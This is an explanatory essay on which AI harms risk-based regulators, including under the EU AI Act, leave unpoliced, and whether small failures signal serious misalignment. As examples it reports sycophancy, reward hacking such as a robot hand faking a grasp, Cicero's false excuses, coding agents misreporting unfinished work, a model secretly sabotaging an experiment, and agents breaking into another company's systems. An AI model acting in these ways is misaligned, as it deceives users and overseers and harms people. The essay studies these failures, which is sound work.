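# Which AI harms regulators leave unpoliced, and whether minor failures warn of serious ones

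## What does it mean to leave an AI harm unpoliced?

Under risk-based regulation, regulators set rules and spend enforcement effort in proportion to the assessed risk of each activity. Environmental, food and financial regulators in many countries work this way, and the European Union based its 2024 AI Act on the same principle. Regulators apply strict rules and inspections to the most serious dangers, and use light rules, voluntary codes or nothing for harms that are small or spread thinly across many people.

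AI systems cause many small harms. For example, a chatbot may praise a bad business plan, or a programming assistant may report a test that it never ran. No single case seems serious enough for a regulator to investigate, but leaving them all unpoliced raises two worries. Millions of small harms may add up to a large one, and the small failures may be signs, or even causes, of a fault in the same systems that could one day do grave damage.

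### Risk, triage and the choice of unit

Risk has a narrower meaning in regulation than in ordinary speech. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the size of a possible harm by its probability. The paper distinguishes risk from hazard, which is a thing's capacity to do harm. A bottle of bleach is equally hazardous in a locked cupboard and on the kitchen floor, but the risk to a toddler is greater when it is on the floor. The paper also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, where nobody knows the probabilities. Uncertainty matters a good deal for AI because nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a future system escapes its developers' control, so applying the formula to that harm requires a guess.

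The AI Act's definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, likewise combines the probability of harm with its severity. In its guide to the Act, RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, counts psychological, social and economic damage as harm, as well as physical damage. A chatbot that deepens someone's despair therefore does harm in this sense, even if nobody loses money.

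Triage means ranking harms by priority and deciding which get little or no attention. Regulators can hardly avoid it because they almost always face many more risks than their resources can target, as The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019) points out. Two agencies with identical risk scores could reasonably disagree, one going after the largest total harm and the other after the worst single outcome, and risk analysis could not settle which is right. Black and Baldwin say that "low risk" means "low priority" for the agency using the label, and another agency with a different caseload might rank the same activity high. A low-tier harm is one that a law or a company's own framework ranks below the level at which binding duties or enforcement begin.

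How serious a risk looks depends largely on what the regulator counts as one risk, a choice that Black and Baldwin call bundling. In their example, a single farm that washes a little effluent into a stream scores very low, but a regulator who scores the practice across thousands of farms finds a huge risk. The same applies to a chatbot. If, to use invented numbers, one conversation in a hundred contained bad advice that cost the user €20, the expected loss would be 20 cents per conversation, too little for any agency to investigate. At 50 million conversations a day, the loss would be €10 million a day. A harm of this kind is diffuse, meaning that it is spread so thinly over so many people that no single case looks serious.

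### Four ways to escape policing

People who complain that nobody regulates some AI harm may mean any of four things.

An AI harm may go unpoliced because no rule covers it. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his plan for a fourth ice-cream shop on the same street is brilliant, and he puts his savings into it. Few laws, if any, forbid a chatbot to overpraise. Malcolm Sparrow of Harvard, who leads a programme for regulators at ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, lists "what to do about risks for which you have no rules" among regulators' ordinary problems.

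A harm can also go unpoliced because it falls below a rule's threshold. The AI Act places heavy duties on AI in certain sensitive fields, including hiring. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) includes a further question for companies with products in those fields, which is whether the system poses a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The maker of a program that only sorts job applications into folders can plausibly answer no. But the program will sometimes misfile an application, and the applicant will never hear back.

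The law may also leave a harm to voluntary codes. Spam filters are a standard example. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as largely unregulated and only recommends that companies follow principles such as fairness and transparency. If a filter hides a landlord's reply, someone can lose a flat even though no one has broken a rule.

A harm can also go unpoliced because nobody enforces the rule that covers it. The German guide explains that the AI Act requires users to be told when they are dealing with an AI system. If a small online shop's support bot signs its messages "Anna" and never discloses that it is software, the shop breaks the law in every chat. An authority with bigger cases may never investigate.

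The remedies differ accordingly: a new rule, a lower threshold, a binding duty in place of a code, more inspectors. The evidence differs too. An unenforced rule leaves violations that an auditor could count. Where there is no rule there are no violations, and official figures will show zero however many people lose money. (Unpoliced does not quite mean lawless. The injured person can perhaps still sue under the general law of contract or negligence, though hardly anyone does so over €20.)

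### How training produces flattery and shortcuts

Many of these small failures come from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers then train it on examples of good answers. After that, they use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this as a loop in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer rates them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

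A program can often check and rate a piece of code or the answer to a maths problem. There is no such check for a letter of condolence, so developers show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. Because people are slow, developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and do most of the scoring. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

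Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how raters' preferences shape this behaviour. People tend to like agreement, and if raters favour answers that endorse what the user already believes, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. In the idealised version of training that the paper analyses, training then scales the probability of each possible answer by a weight that rises exponentially with the answer's score. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average weight than the correcting ones.

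In a made-up example, a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers before this stage and corrects it in 80%. If agreeing answers then get double weight, their share rises to (0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), or one third. Doubling the training pressure raises the weight from two to four and the share to one half. A model that never agreed with the claim would stay at zero, because zero times any weight is zero.

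OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, after it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the scores for GPT‑4o. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks the clicks, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift, along with other changes in the same update.

Human ratings explain only part of sycophancy, however. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two habits. Base models already lean towards a claim stated in the question, before any rater has seen an answer. The habit of dropping a correct answer because the user objects comes largely from later training.

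Reward hacking is scoring well in training or on a task in a way the designers did not intend. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the best-known case in *AI Finds A Way*. Researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game and used the game's points as its score, assuming that a program that earned many points would also win races. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

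Dharna and colleagues also describe a robot hand that was meant to learn to grasp objects, while people watched on a screen and judged whether it had succeeded. It learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding something. This is close to sycophancy, because in both cases a person's impression is used as a proxy for what the designers want, and training strengthens whatever produces that impression. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

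### Manipulation, deception and serious misalignment

Subtle manipulation influences a person's choices by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, without an obvious lie or threat. Dharna and colleagues' collection includes an example from Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Meta had trained Cicero not to misstate its plans. When it was about to turn on another player, it often stopped writing to them, because a filter removed the honest messages as strategically unwise. Cicero said nothing false by staying silent, but the other player was left relying on an ally who was about to attack.

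After a move that was bound to annoy an ally, Cicero often opened the next round by apologizing and saying something like it hadn't seen the message in time. This excuse was false, so it counts as minor deception, which is a false or misleading statement by a model with small immediate stakes. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands for a programmer, provide everyday examples. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose database lacked some tables. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again only after that, and found that its routine had been discarding every database command.

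When an agent misreports its work, it is hard to tell from outside whether it lied or was only careless. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) avoids this problem by defining overclaiming without reference to intent. An agent overclaims when, in its final answer, it claims an action or a level of completion that its own record contradicts, such as reading a file it never opened. This differs from sycophancy, because the user has expressed no view to echo, and from hallucination, the invention of facts, which one checks against the source material or the world rather than the agent's log. "Minor" refers only to the stakes. A false report that "all tests passed" is minor for a hobby website but serious for software that sets drug doses.

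Misalignment in the broad sense covers any system that pursues aims its developers did not intend, including the boat in the lagoon. Serious misalignment is the narrower case of a capable model pursuing such aims in ways that could cause grave harm, for instance by sabotage or unauthorised intrusion. In a test that Anthropic describes, a model doing research work objected to the experiment. It secretly replaced the values the experiment needed with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Outside the laboratory, the best-known case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

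### Accumulation, shared cause and escalation

The suspicion that small failures matter more than they seem to combines three claims, and people often switch between them when they argue about it.

Accumulation is the claim that many small harms add up to a large one. It requires no hidden fault in the model and would hold even if AI systems could do nothing worse than flatter their users. It does require that the typical harm be real, that many people be exposed, and that the harms neither cancel out nor fade. If users soon learn to discount a chatbot's praise, the total harm shrinks without a regulator's help. But a few models serve a very large number of people, so a model's bias pushes all its users in the same direction, whereas a thousand bad human advisers would err in different directions. The total may also not grow smoothly. Black and Baldwin note that accumulating risks can cross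 thresholds of tolerance, so that one more small addition matters far more than the ones before it.

Shared cause is the claim that minor and serious failures come from the same flaw, so that the minor ones reveal the serious ones. The obvious candidate is training that rewards the appearance of success, which might produce a false test report in one model and concealed sabotage in a more capable one. For the minor failure to serve as a warning, it must also be more common in models that have the dangerous flaw than in models that lack it. Suppose that one model in ten has the flaw and that all of those flatter their users. If 95% of the models without the flaw also flatter, then seeing a model flatter raises the estimated chance that it is dangerous from 10% to about 10.5%, which is too little to be useful. If only 20% of them flatter, the estimate rises to about 36%.

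Escalation is the claim that minor failures, when rewarded or left uncorrected, make serious ones more likely. Yang and colleagues describe a possible first step, in which an evaluator credits an agent for what it says it accomplished without checking the record. Training on that evaluator's scores may then reinforce the false reporting. For the claim to hold, the model must also generalize from overstating a test result to deceiving people when much more is at stake. It might instead learn something narrow, such as that a particular grader never opens the log files. Escalation can also happen through people, if engineers who see a false report every week stop checking.

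A minor failure is a precursor of a serious one if the two share a cause or if the minor one escalates into the serious one. A developer can tell these cases apart by correcting the minor failure and checking what happens to the serious one. If false reports escalate into sabotage, training a model not to make them makes sabotage less likely. If the two only share a cause, that training may not reduce the risk of sabotage, because it leaves the underlying flaw in place and removes the symptom that would have revealed it.

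Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false. Flattery might cost the public billions without indicating which models are dangerous. False test reports might reliably indicate a deeper flaw while causing trivial losses and making nothing worse. Rewarding a model for cheating might teach it to do serious harm even if it had no flaw beforehand. A regulator who believes only that small harms add up has reason to police them, starting with the most widespread, while one who believes only that small and serious harms share a cause could leave the small ones unpunished as long as someone counts them.

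## Why do regulators rank harms and leave the lowest alone?

A regulator that policed every small AI failure would have to take inspectors off other work, because budgets seldom grow when an agency finds more to do. An inspector who spends a week on a flattering chatbot has a week less for other dangers. Defenders of triage add that inspection burdens the people inspected, including those doing little wrong.

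### Three million inspections

In 2004 the British finance minister asked Philip Hampton, a businessman, how to make inspection cheaper for firms without lowering standards. Hampton (2005), in *Reducing administrative burdens*, counted 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together made more than 3 million inspections a year. Many of the visits went to the wrong places. In 2002–03 trading standards officers, who check such things as shop scales and pub measures, reached only 60% of high-risk premises but made over 72,000 visits to low-risk ones, about twice as many as to high-risk ones. They also tested 22% of alcohol measures but only 10% of traders' weights, though the weights they tested were three times as likely to be wrong (6% against 2%).

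The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, had to visit every licensed waste site at least four times a year, and it went to one pet cemetery eight times. After it began to score waste sites by risk, it cut its inspections of them by a third, from 125,000 a year to 84,000. Hampton estimated that his proposals could spare around a million inspections a year across all the regulators. (Fewer visits are a saving only if pollution does not rise as a result.)

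Needless visits and forms also take up firms' time, especially at small firms. Hampton cites a bank's survey in which businesses with two employees spent over six hours per employee each month on government regulation and paperwork, compared with two hours in businesses with more than 50. He separates the cost of meeting a rule, such as fitting a filter to a chimney, from the cost of proving compliance. An environmentalist and a factory owner may disagree about the filter, but neither gains from unnecessary paperwork. Similarly, if a law required every chatbot maker to log and report each case of flattery, a large developer could hire a department to do it, but a company of two people might give up.

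Along with less regulation, Hampton wanted agencies to spend the time they saved on advice, and he wanted heavier penalties for persistent offenders. In one of his cases, a court fined a man £30,000 for dumping toxic waste, a job that had earned him £60,000. The government took up the idea of ranking by risk. The National Audit Office's *Regulatory quality* (2008) reviewed how five regulators were carrying it out. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) reports that by 2010 every UK regulator had a legal duty to use a risk-based framework.

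Malcolm Sparrow came to a similar view by studying how inspectors and police officers work. In the introduction to his book *The Regulatory Craft*, which Brookings (2016) put online, he calls it a myth that agencies enforce the law uniformly. Officers let violations go because they are on their way to something more important, there are too many violators to choose between, or the offender is a friend. If somebody is going to choose anyway, an advantage of publishing a ranking is that outsiders can argue with it.

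Sparrow advised regulators to "pick important problems and fix them". In a talk reported in ANZSOG's *Malcolm Sparrow tells NRCoP Conference how to be a problem-centric regulator* (2023), he said he has regretted the slogan ever since, because regulators take offence and reply that they already do this. He then asks them who picks the problems, how often, from what list, and where the agency has written down its criteria.

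Sparrow's example is a safety agency that sends thousands of inspections to hospitals because hospitals are dangerous workplaces. He calls that targeting and does not count it as solving a problem. If the agency instead takes up back injuries among nurses, it has a problem narrow enough to fix, perhaps within a year or two. Its team decides how to measure success before looking for a solution. Once the harm has fallen by, say, 90%, the agency returns to ordinary monitoring and moves on. A strained back is a modest injury, but it qualifies because it is common and someone can do something about it, so the method does not reserve attention for catastrophes.

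### Permission not to act

American law gives agencies wide freedom to leave violations alone. The leading case began when prisoners sentenced to die by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), arguing that it had never approved the drugs for executions and that untrained staff might cause a painful death. They asked it to require warnings on the drugs, seize them from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The FDA refused because it doubted that it had jurisdiction and, regardless, generally acted on unapproved uses only when it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

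In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they have no power to review an agency's decision not to enforce. All nine justices sided with the agency, and Justice Rehnquist wrote for eight of them. He reasoned that an agency cannot act against "each technical violation" and has to consider whether it is likely to win, whether it has the staff, and whether another violation deserves the money more. He added that an agency knows its own caseload better than a judge does, and that when it declines to act, it uses no force against anyone's liberty or property.

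Congress can override the presumption by writing guidelines for enforcement into the statute, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion*. For instance, a law on union elections said that the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a member's complaint and sue if there is probable cause. Before *Heckler*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges could review his refusal to sue. In *Heckler*, the justices did not decide what should happen if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Justice Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but thought the presumption conflicted with the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce while deferring to any agency that was honestly choosing among priorities.

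So a person who wants an American agency to address flattery by chatbots has little chance of winning in court, unless Congress has told the agency when it must act. European regulators often have less freedom. The agencies that Black and Baldwin studied had to inspect some activities they would have dropped based on their own analysis, and the EU's AI Act sets much of the ranking by law.

### Four kinds of low risk

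Black and Baldwin wrote their 2012 paper after a research project with the environmental regulators of England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic. Most of what such agencies oversee is low-risk, such as septic tanks, dry cleaners and small oil depots. The label "low risk" expresses an agency's priorities, so money can influence it. An agency may classify only as many risks as "high" as it can afford to handle, and a department that wants more staff may exaggerate the risks it oversees. A low score may therefore reflect an agency's budget more than the actual risk to the environment.

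The paper distinguishes low-risk activities that are harmless by nature (inherent low risks) from those that are harmless only because somebody is controlling them well (net low risks). It also sorts both kinds by whether the risk will stay the same until the regulator next reviews its strategy, or may change or accumulate before then. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Type of low risk | Why the risk is low now | What could raise it | AI example |
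|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent, stable | The activity cannot cause intolerable harm | Very little | A program that suggests crossword answers |
| Net, stable | Good management prevents intolerable harm | Very little, as long as management stays good | A bank's chatbot that passes every question about loans to trained staff |
| Inherent, may change or accumulate | The activity, as now organised, cannot cause intolerable harm | A change in the activity, or many small harms combining | Mild flattery by a chatbot with millions of users |
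| Net, may change or accumulate | Good management prevents intolerable harm for the moment | A lapse in management, or many small harms combining | A coding agent whose false reports an engineer catches, until the engineer stops checking |

A regulator can safely ignore the crossword program for years. The coding agent might receive the same low score, but only because the engineer acts as a safeguard, and regulators are not very good at judging such safeguards. Black and Baldwin report in their 2010 paper that when some regulators reviewed old assessments, they found that their supervisors had routinely overrated the quality of firms' controls by about 30%.

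The 2012 paper gives several reasons why ignoring low risks is dangerous. They can grow when a factory changes its process, managers become complacent, or the regulator cuts inspections and nobody feels watched. The public may also reject the ranking. Noise and smells do modest damage to the environment, but residents expect the regulator to deal with them. If something goes wrong at a site ranked low, officials must explain why it was a low priority and, harder still, why it will remain one. Inspectors who used to visit a site three times a year may not believe that one visit in three years works as well. The law may also require the agency to keep watching low-risk sites.

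Of these reasons, only growth makes the harm itself worse. The others mainly concern the agency's reputation, staff and legal position, and a confident agency might decide to put up with the criticism. Research cited by Black and Baldwin gives some support for that choice. It suggests that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between them make little or no difference to how fast compliance decays.

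### Ten thousand farms

Accumulation is harder to dismiss, because the total harm can become serious without any single site getting worse. To put invented numbers on Black and Baldwin's farm example, suppose that 10,000 farms each wash one unit of effluent a day into a river that can absorb 5,000 units a day without damage. A regulator who scores each farm separately correctly finds that it uses 0.02% of the river's capacity, and so puts all 10,000 farms in the lowest category. But together the farms discharge twice what the river can absorb, so a regulator who scored the activity as a whole would rank it near the top of the list.

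The unit of assessment also affects which remedies look sensible. If the agency can afford to inspect 100 farms and stops them discharging, 9,900 units of discharge still reach the river. A rule that made every farm halve its discharge would cut the total to 5,000, the most the river can absorb. Scoring each farm separately can also miss when the harm starts. The river is healthy with 4,900 farms discharging, but if another 200 start, the total passes the limit, although the original farms have done nothing new and no score has changed.

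But adding up can mislead too. If the same 10,000 farms were spread evenly along a hundred such rivers, each river would receive 100 units and come to no harm, yet the national total would still cause alarm. A regulator who adds widely enough can make almost any common activity look grave, which makes the ranking useless. The total has to cover the place where the harm collects, which for effluent is the river. For a chatbot's flattery, it might be the individual user, who hears it every day, or a whole public that hears the same bias, and it is not obvious which. AI is easier to score than farming in one respect, because one company controls all of a chatbot's conversations while the farms have thousands of owners. A regulator could therefore score the model as a single source.

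Black and Baldwin also see a practical difficulty. Regulators are supposed to spend little on low risks, including on measuring them, so the scores are crude and the checks infrequent. As a result, an agency is most likely to miss accumulation among low risks, which it watches least closely.

They surveyed just over a hundred field officers at the four agencies in the summer of 2010 about how this worked in practice. The officers said their agencies were generally good at identifying changes in risk, mainly through inspections and the regular reports that firms must file. Yet many also said such changes were very hard to spot, and that their agency often noticed them only after a complaint. Some named cumulative risks as a particular problem for enforcement. The responses also suggested that the government's drive to reduce burdens on business was making this harder. That is a problem for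 Hampton's programme, because he wanted to reduce the inspections and reports that agencies use to notice when a small risk has grown.

The survey is weak evidence of how well the agencies performed. The officers were grading their own employers, and more than half worked for the Environment Agency. Black and Baldwin warn that contented staff may have stopped thinking critically, and staff in senior policy jobs were less satisfied than those in the field. Still, officers had little reason to invent the agencies' dependence on complaints. That dependence matters for AI because harm from a chatbot can be harder to notice than dead fish or bad smells. Someone flattered into a poor decision may never suspect the chatbot, and so never complain.

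Financial regulators made the same mistake on a far larger scale before the crisis of 2008. They examined banks one at a time and paid little attention to the risks arising from connections between them. According to *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016), the financial economics of the time held that checking the stability of each bank was enough. Even a diligent inspector could miss the danger, because the scoring system had no entry for it.

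### What pushes a harm up or down the list

Baldwin and Black's 2016 paper attributes regulators' priorities to three kinds of influence. The first is theory, such as the economics of banking. The second is the agency's circumstances, meaning its legal powers, money and the data it happens to collect. The third is politics, including the agency's need to protect its reputation.

A regulator's funding can determine whether it scores individual sites or practices common to a whole industry. In Britain and Ireland, licence fees fund the environmental regulators, and firms pay more for sites in higher risk categories. An agency that moves a site to a lower category loses income. Firms that pay for inspection also want to see an inspector on their premises, so the agency looks for dangers at individual sites, and nobody pays it to study industry-wide practices. In the farm example, the agency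 would inspect the farms well but neglect the river.

Legal powers also affect which harms regulators address. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, officials at the American agency responsible for offshore drilling knew that new drilling technology carried serious environmental risks. But no rules covered the technology and the officials had no power to act, so the agency did not treat the risks as part of its work.

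Political pressure can keep an agency from using the powers it has. Black and Baldwin argue in the 2010 paper that regulators need a "political licence" before they can act aggressively. After the financial crisis, the chairman of Britain's financial regulator and the governor of the Bank of England both told Parliament about the hostility they would have faced if they had restrained the banks during the boom.

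The Financial Conduct Authority, which protects users of financial services in the UK, has said openly that it gives less weight to diffuse harm. It counts a total consumer loss above £150 million as a regulatory failure, but not one below £30 million. Between the two figures, it considers who lost the money. Baldwin and Black report that it gives lower priority to many people losing £100 each than to fewer people losing £3,000 each, even when the total is the same.

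Regulators have good reason to rank a £3,000 loss above a £100 one, since the larger loss is more likely to take all of a family's savings. But they assess each case separately, so a family that loses £100 to each of thirty products is £3,000 poorer without any single case counting as serious. Harm adds up in much the same way for a person who takes slightly bad advice from several AI systems every week.

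### What the alternatives leave out

The obvious alternatives to triage also leave some harms alone. If Sparrow is right, an agency that promised to enforce every rule equally would only leave the choice of which rules to enforce to individual officers, who seldom have to explain it. If the agency followed complaints instead, it would miss harms that victims don't notice.

Paying more attention to small harms has a poor record of its own. Baldwin and Black describe inquiries into mining and chemical disasters which found that safety inspectors had concentrated on slips and trips rather than on explosions. Britain's financial regulator, similarly, spent its time before the crisis on the mis-selling of retail products and on the consequences of an insurer's collapse, and very little on the chance that a large bank might fail. Common, visible problems can fill the whole working week. This is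 probably the best evidence for triage, and anyone who wants agencies to police minor AI failures needs an answer to it. (Whether a slip can also warn of an explosion is a separate matter.)

An agency could instead rank harms by how cheaply it can reduce them. Black and Baldwin compare two imaginary companies. Scatterco presents 90 units of risk, but it is disorganised and works from many sites, so £5,000 of enforcement lowers its risk only to 70. Millco presents 80 units, but it has one site and cooperative managers, so the same £5,000 lowers its risk to 20. A regulator that always starts with the biggest risk removes 20 units when it could have removed 60. By this reasoning, a low-tier AI harm might deserve attention first if a single change by one developer would remove most of it. The drawback is that difficult companies face less enforcement, and others learn that being difficult helps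 them.

Scotland's environmental regulator tried Sparrow's method from 2009. Senior staff proposed about half a dozen projects, then consulted managers more widely so that the "pet projects of the loudest shouters" would not win. They drew up a top ten and reduced it to six or seven. But they spread the projects across departments to avoid seeming to favour anyone, a consideration unrelated to the size of the harm. The agency also had to continue ordinary licensing and inspection, partly because European law required it. Its income depended on permits issued under four separate legal regimes, so it sought a new law that would let it charge more flexibly. Baldwin and Black also warn that an agency using the method may choose politically prominent problems and neglect less visible ones that may be more serious.

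Baldwin and Black want regulators to be open about how they choose and rank risks, including when the reason is public concern rather than a technical assessment. They do not oppose risk-based regulation or Sparrow's approach. An agency that followed their advice and ranked chatbot flattery low would have to disclose whether it had scored the single conversation, the user or the model. A critic could then challenge that choice without arguing that the agency should police everything.

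## Which AI harms does the EU AI Act leave without binding rules?

European Union legislators did most of the ranking of AI risks in advance, instead of leaving someone to assess each case afterwards. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) calls this a "top-down approach to risk". The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) lists the AI Act's four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal to no risk. A company therefore learns its duties mostly by checking whether its product is on a list.

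| Category | What belongs in it | What the Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Listed practices, such as harmful manipulation and social scoring | Nobody may sell or use such a system; fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 February 2025; two newer bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High | Safety parts of regulated products; listed uses in eight areas, such as hiring | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, checks before sale and monitoring afterwards | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
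| Transparency | Chatbots, generated media, emotion recognition | Disclosure to the people affected; machine-readable marks on generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from generators already on the market |
| Minimal or none | Everything else | Support for staff's understanding of AI; voluntary codes beyond that | 2 February 2025 |

A system can belong to two categories. For instance, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also disclose that it is software.

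The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced several of these dates when it amended the Act. Publications disagree about when the EU adopted it because several steps could count as adoption. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of both signed the regulation on 8 July, the date in its title. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

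The amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for products. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had not set up their authorities in time. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates has to comply only if it later changes the design significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As of December 2026, a firm that sells hiring software therefore does not have to meet any of the main high-risk duties.

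A hypothetical AI assistant can show where the Act leaves small harms without binding rules. A company offers it to adults across the EU for help with anything from emails to investments, and 20 million people use it. The assistant habitually overpraises users' plans. Most users lose nothing, but a few accept a worse job or overspend on a kitchen. Averaged across all users, the loss is €40 per person a year, or €800 million in total.

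### When manipulation is illegal

To apply the Act's ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), to this assistant, an authority has to prove every element of its long definition, even though the ban looks like the obvious rule to use.

The article covers only harm that begins with a technique that is either subliminal, meaning it works outside a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The assistant's praise is not subliminal, because anyone can read it. It could still be manipulative, because Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

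The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, say that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, including by exploiting human feedback. The word "purposefully" may therefore not protect a company whose model learned from human ratings to flatter users, even if nobody intended it. But the guidelines are not binding, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes, and authorities must assess each case on its facts.

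The authority must then show an objective or an effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and legislators widened it so that a harmful effect is enough. This helps the case against the assistant, because its maker wants satisfied customers and does not intend to make them poorer.

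The system must materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably" impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take one they would not otherwise have taken. This is hard to prove for any single user, who might have bought the expensive kitchen anyway. It would be easier to prove for users as a group, because the company could give a random half of them a blunter version and compare what the two halves do. The Act does not require the company to run that experiment.

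Finally, the ban requires that the user, another person or a group suffer "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to suffer it. Recital 29 mentions important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. A loss of €40 a year is far below that level, which is the most plausible reason the ban would not cover the assistant.

Small harms might be covered if they add up. Recital 29 includes "harms that may be accumulated over time", and the Commission's guidelines list cumulative effects among the factors to weigh, along with severity, scale, reversibility and the victim's vulnerability. An assistant that encouraged a sick man night after night to stop his treatment could therefore break the law even if no single message did much damage. But the average user of the flattering assistant loses €400 over ten years, which is probably still too little to count.

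Adding up the harm across people would give a very different answer. Article 5(1)(a) protects a "group of persons", and 20 million people who together lose €800 million a year are arguably a group that has suffered significant harm. But the recital mentions only accumulation over time, not across people, so a company could argue that each member must suffer significant harm. The wording does not settle which reading is right, so the answer depends on bundling, the choice of what to count as one risk.

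The company could also defend itself by citing Recital 29, which exempts "common and legitimate commercial practices" that comply with other law. It would probably argue that a cheerful AI assistant is no different from a cheerful shop assistant.

Article 5(1)(b) forbids systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty, even if they use no manipulative technique. The hypothetical assistant flatters all adults alike, and loneliness alone is not a listed vulnerability. The harm must again be significant. Because the article refers only to harm to "that person or another person", and not to a group, adding up small losses across people is even harder to justify here.

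In 2026 legislators added bans on AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. An authority has to show either that the system's purpose is to produce such material, or that this is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. It does not have to prove significant harm in each case. A similar rule on flattery would depend on what the developer had done to prevent it, which an inspector could largely check from the developer's own files.

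Nobody has much experience enforcing the older bans either. In the first article of its series on the bans, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement in the first year. The Forum says the bans became enforceable on 2 August 2025, while the Commission's report gives 2 August 2026. The dates probably differ because parts of the Act began to apply at different times. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the chapter on penalties applied from August 2025, but the chapter on market surveillance applied from the Act's general start date a year later.

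When the Commission consulted member states in 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list of bans. They pointed out that they had few concrete cases to judge it by. This is reasonable, but it means that if nobody investigates a harm, there will be no evidence for adding it to the list.

### The eight areas and the way out of them

A system is high-risk under Article 6 if it is a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law already requires an outside check. It is also high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

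A system's classification depends on the intended purpose its provider states in the instructions and sales material. The flattering assistant is sold for general help, so it falls outside all eight areas, whatever users ask it. If an employer turns it into a tool for ranking applicants, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. The original maker must then normally share documentation, but the amended Article 25 removes that duty if the maker has clearly stated that the assistant is not to be made into a high-risk system.

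Article 6(3) exempts some systems within the eight areas. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption covers four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task, such as converting application forms into one format;
- improving something a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, provided that it does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
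- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, also sets out the procedure for claiming it. The provider does its own assessment, documents it before the system goes on the market, and registers the system. Authorities may ask to see the document. The 2026 amendment kept registration but requires less information.

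Suppose a program polishes reports teachers have already written, and slightly softens the criticism in 300,000 of them. No pupil suffers significant harm, but some parents learn too late that their child is struggling with reading. The provider could plausibly claim the exemption, and its own assessment might then be the only official document about the risk. Because the program is not high-risk, the provider would also escape the Act's duty to monitor it after sale, and that monitoring might have revealed the softening.

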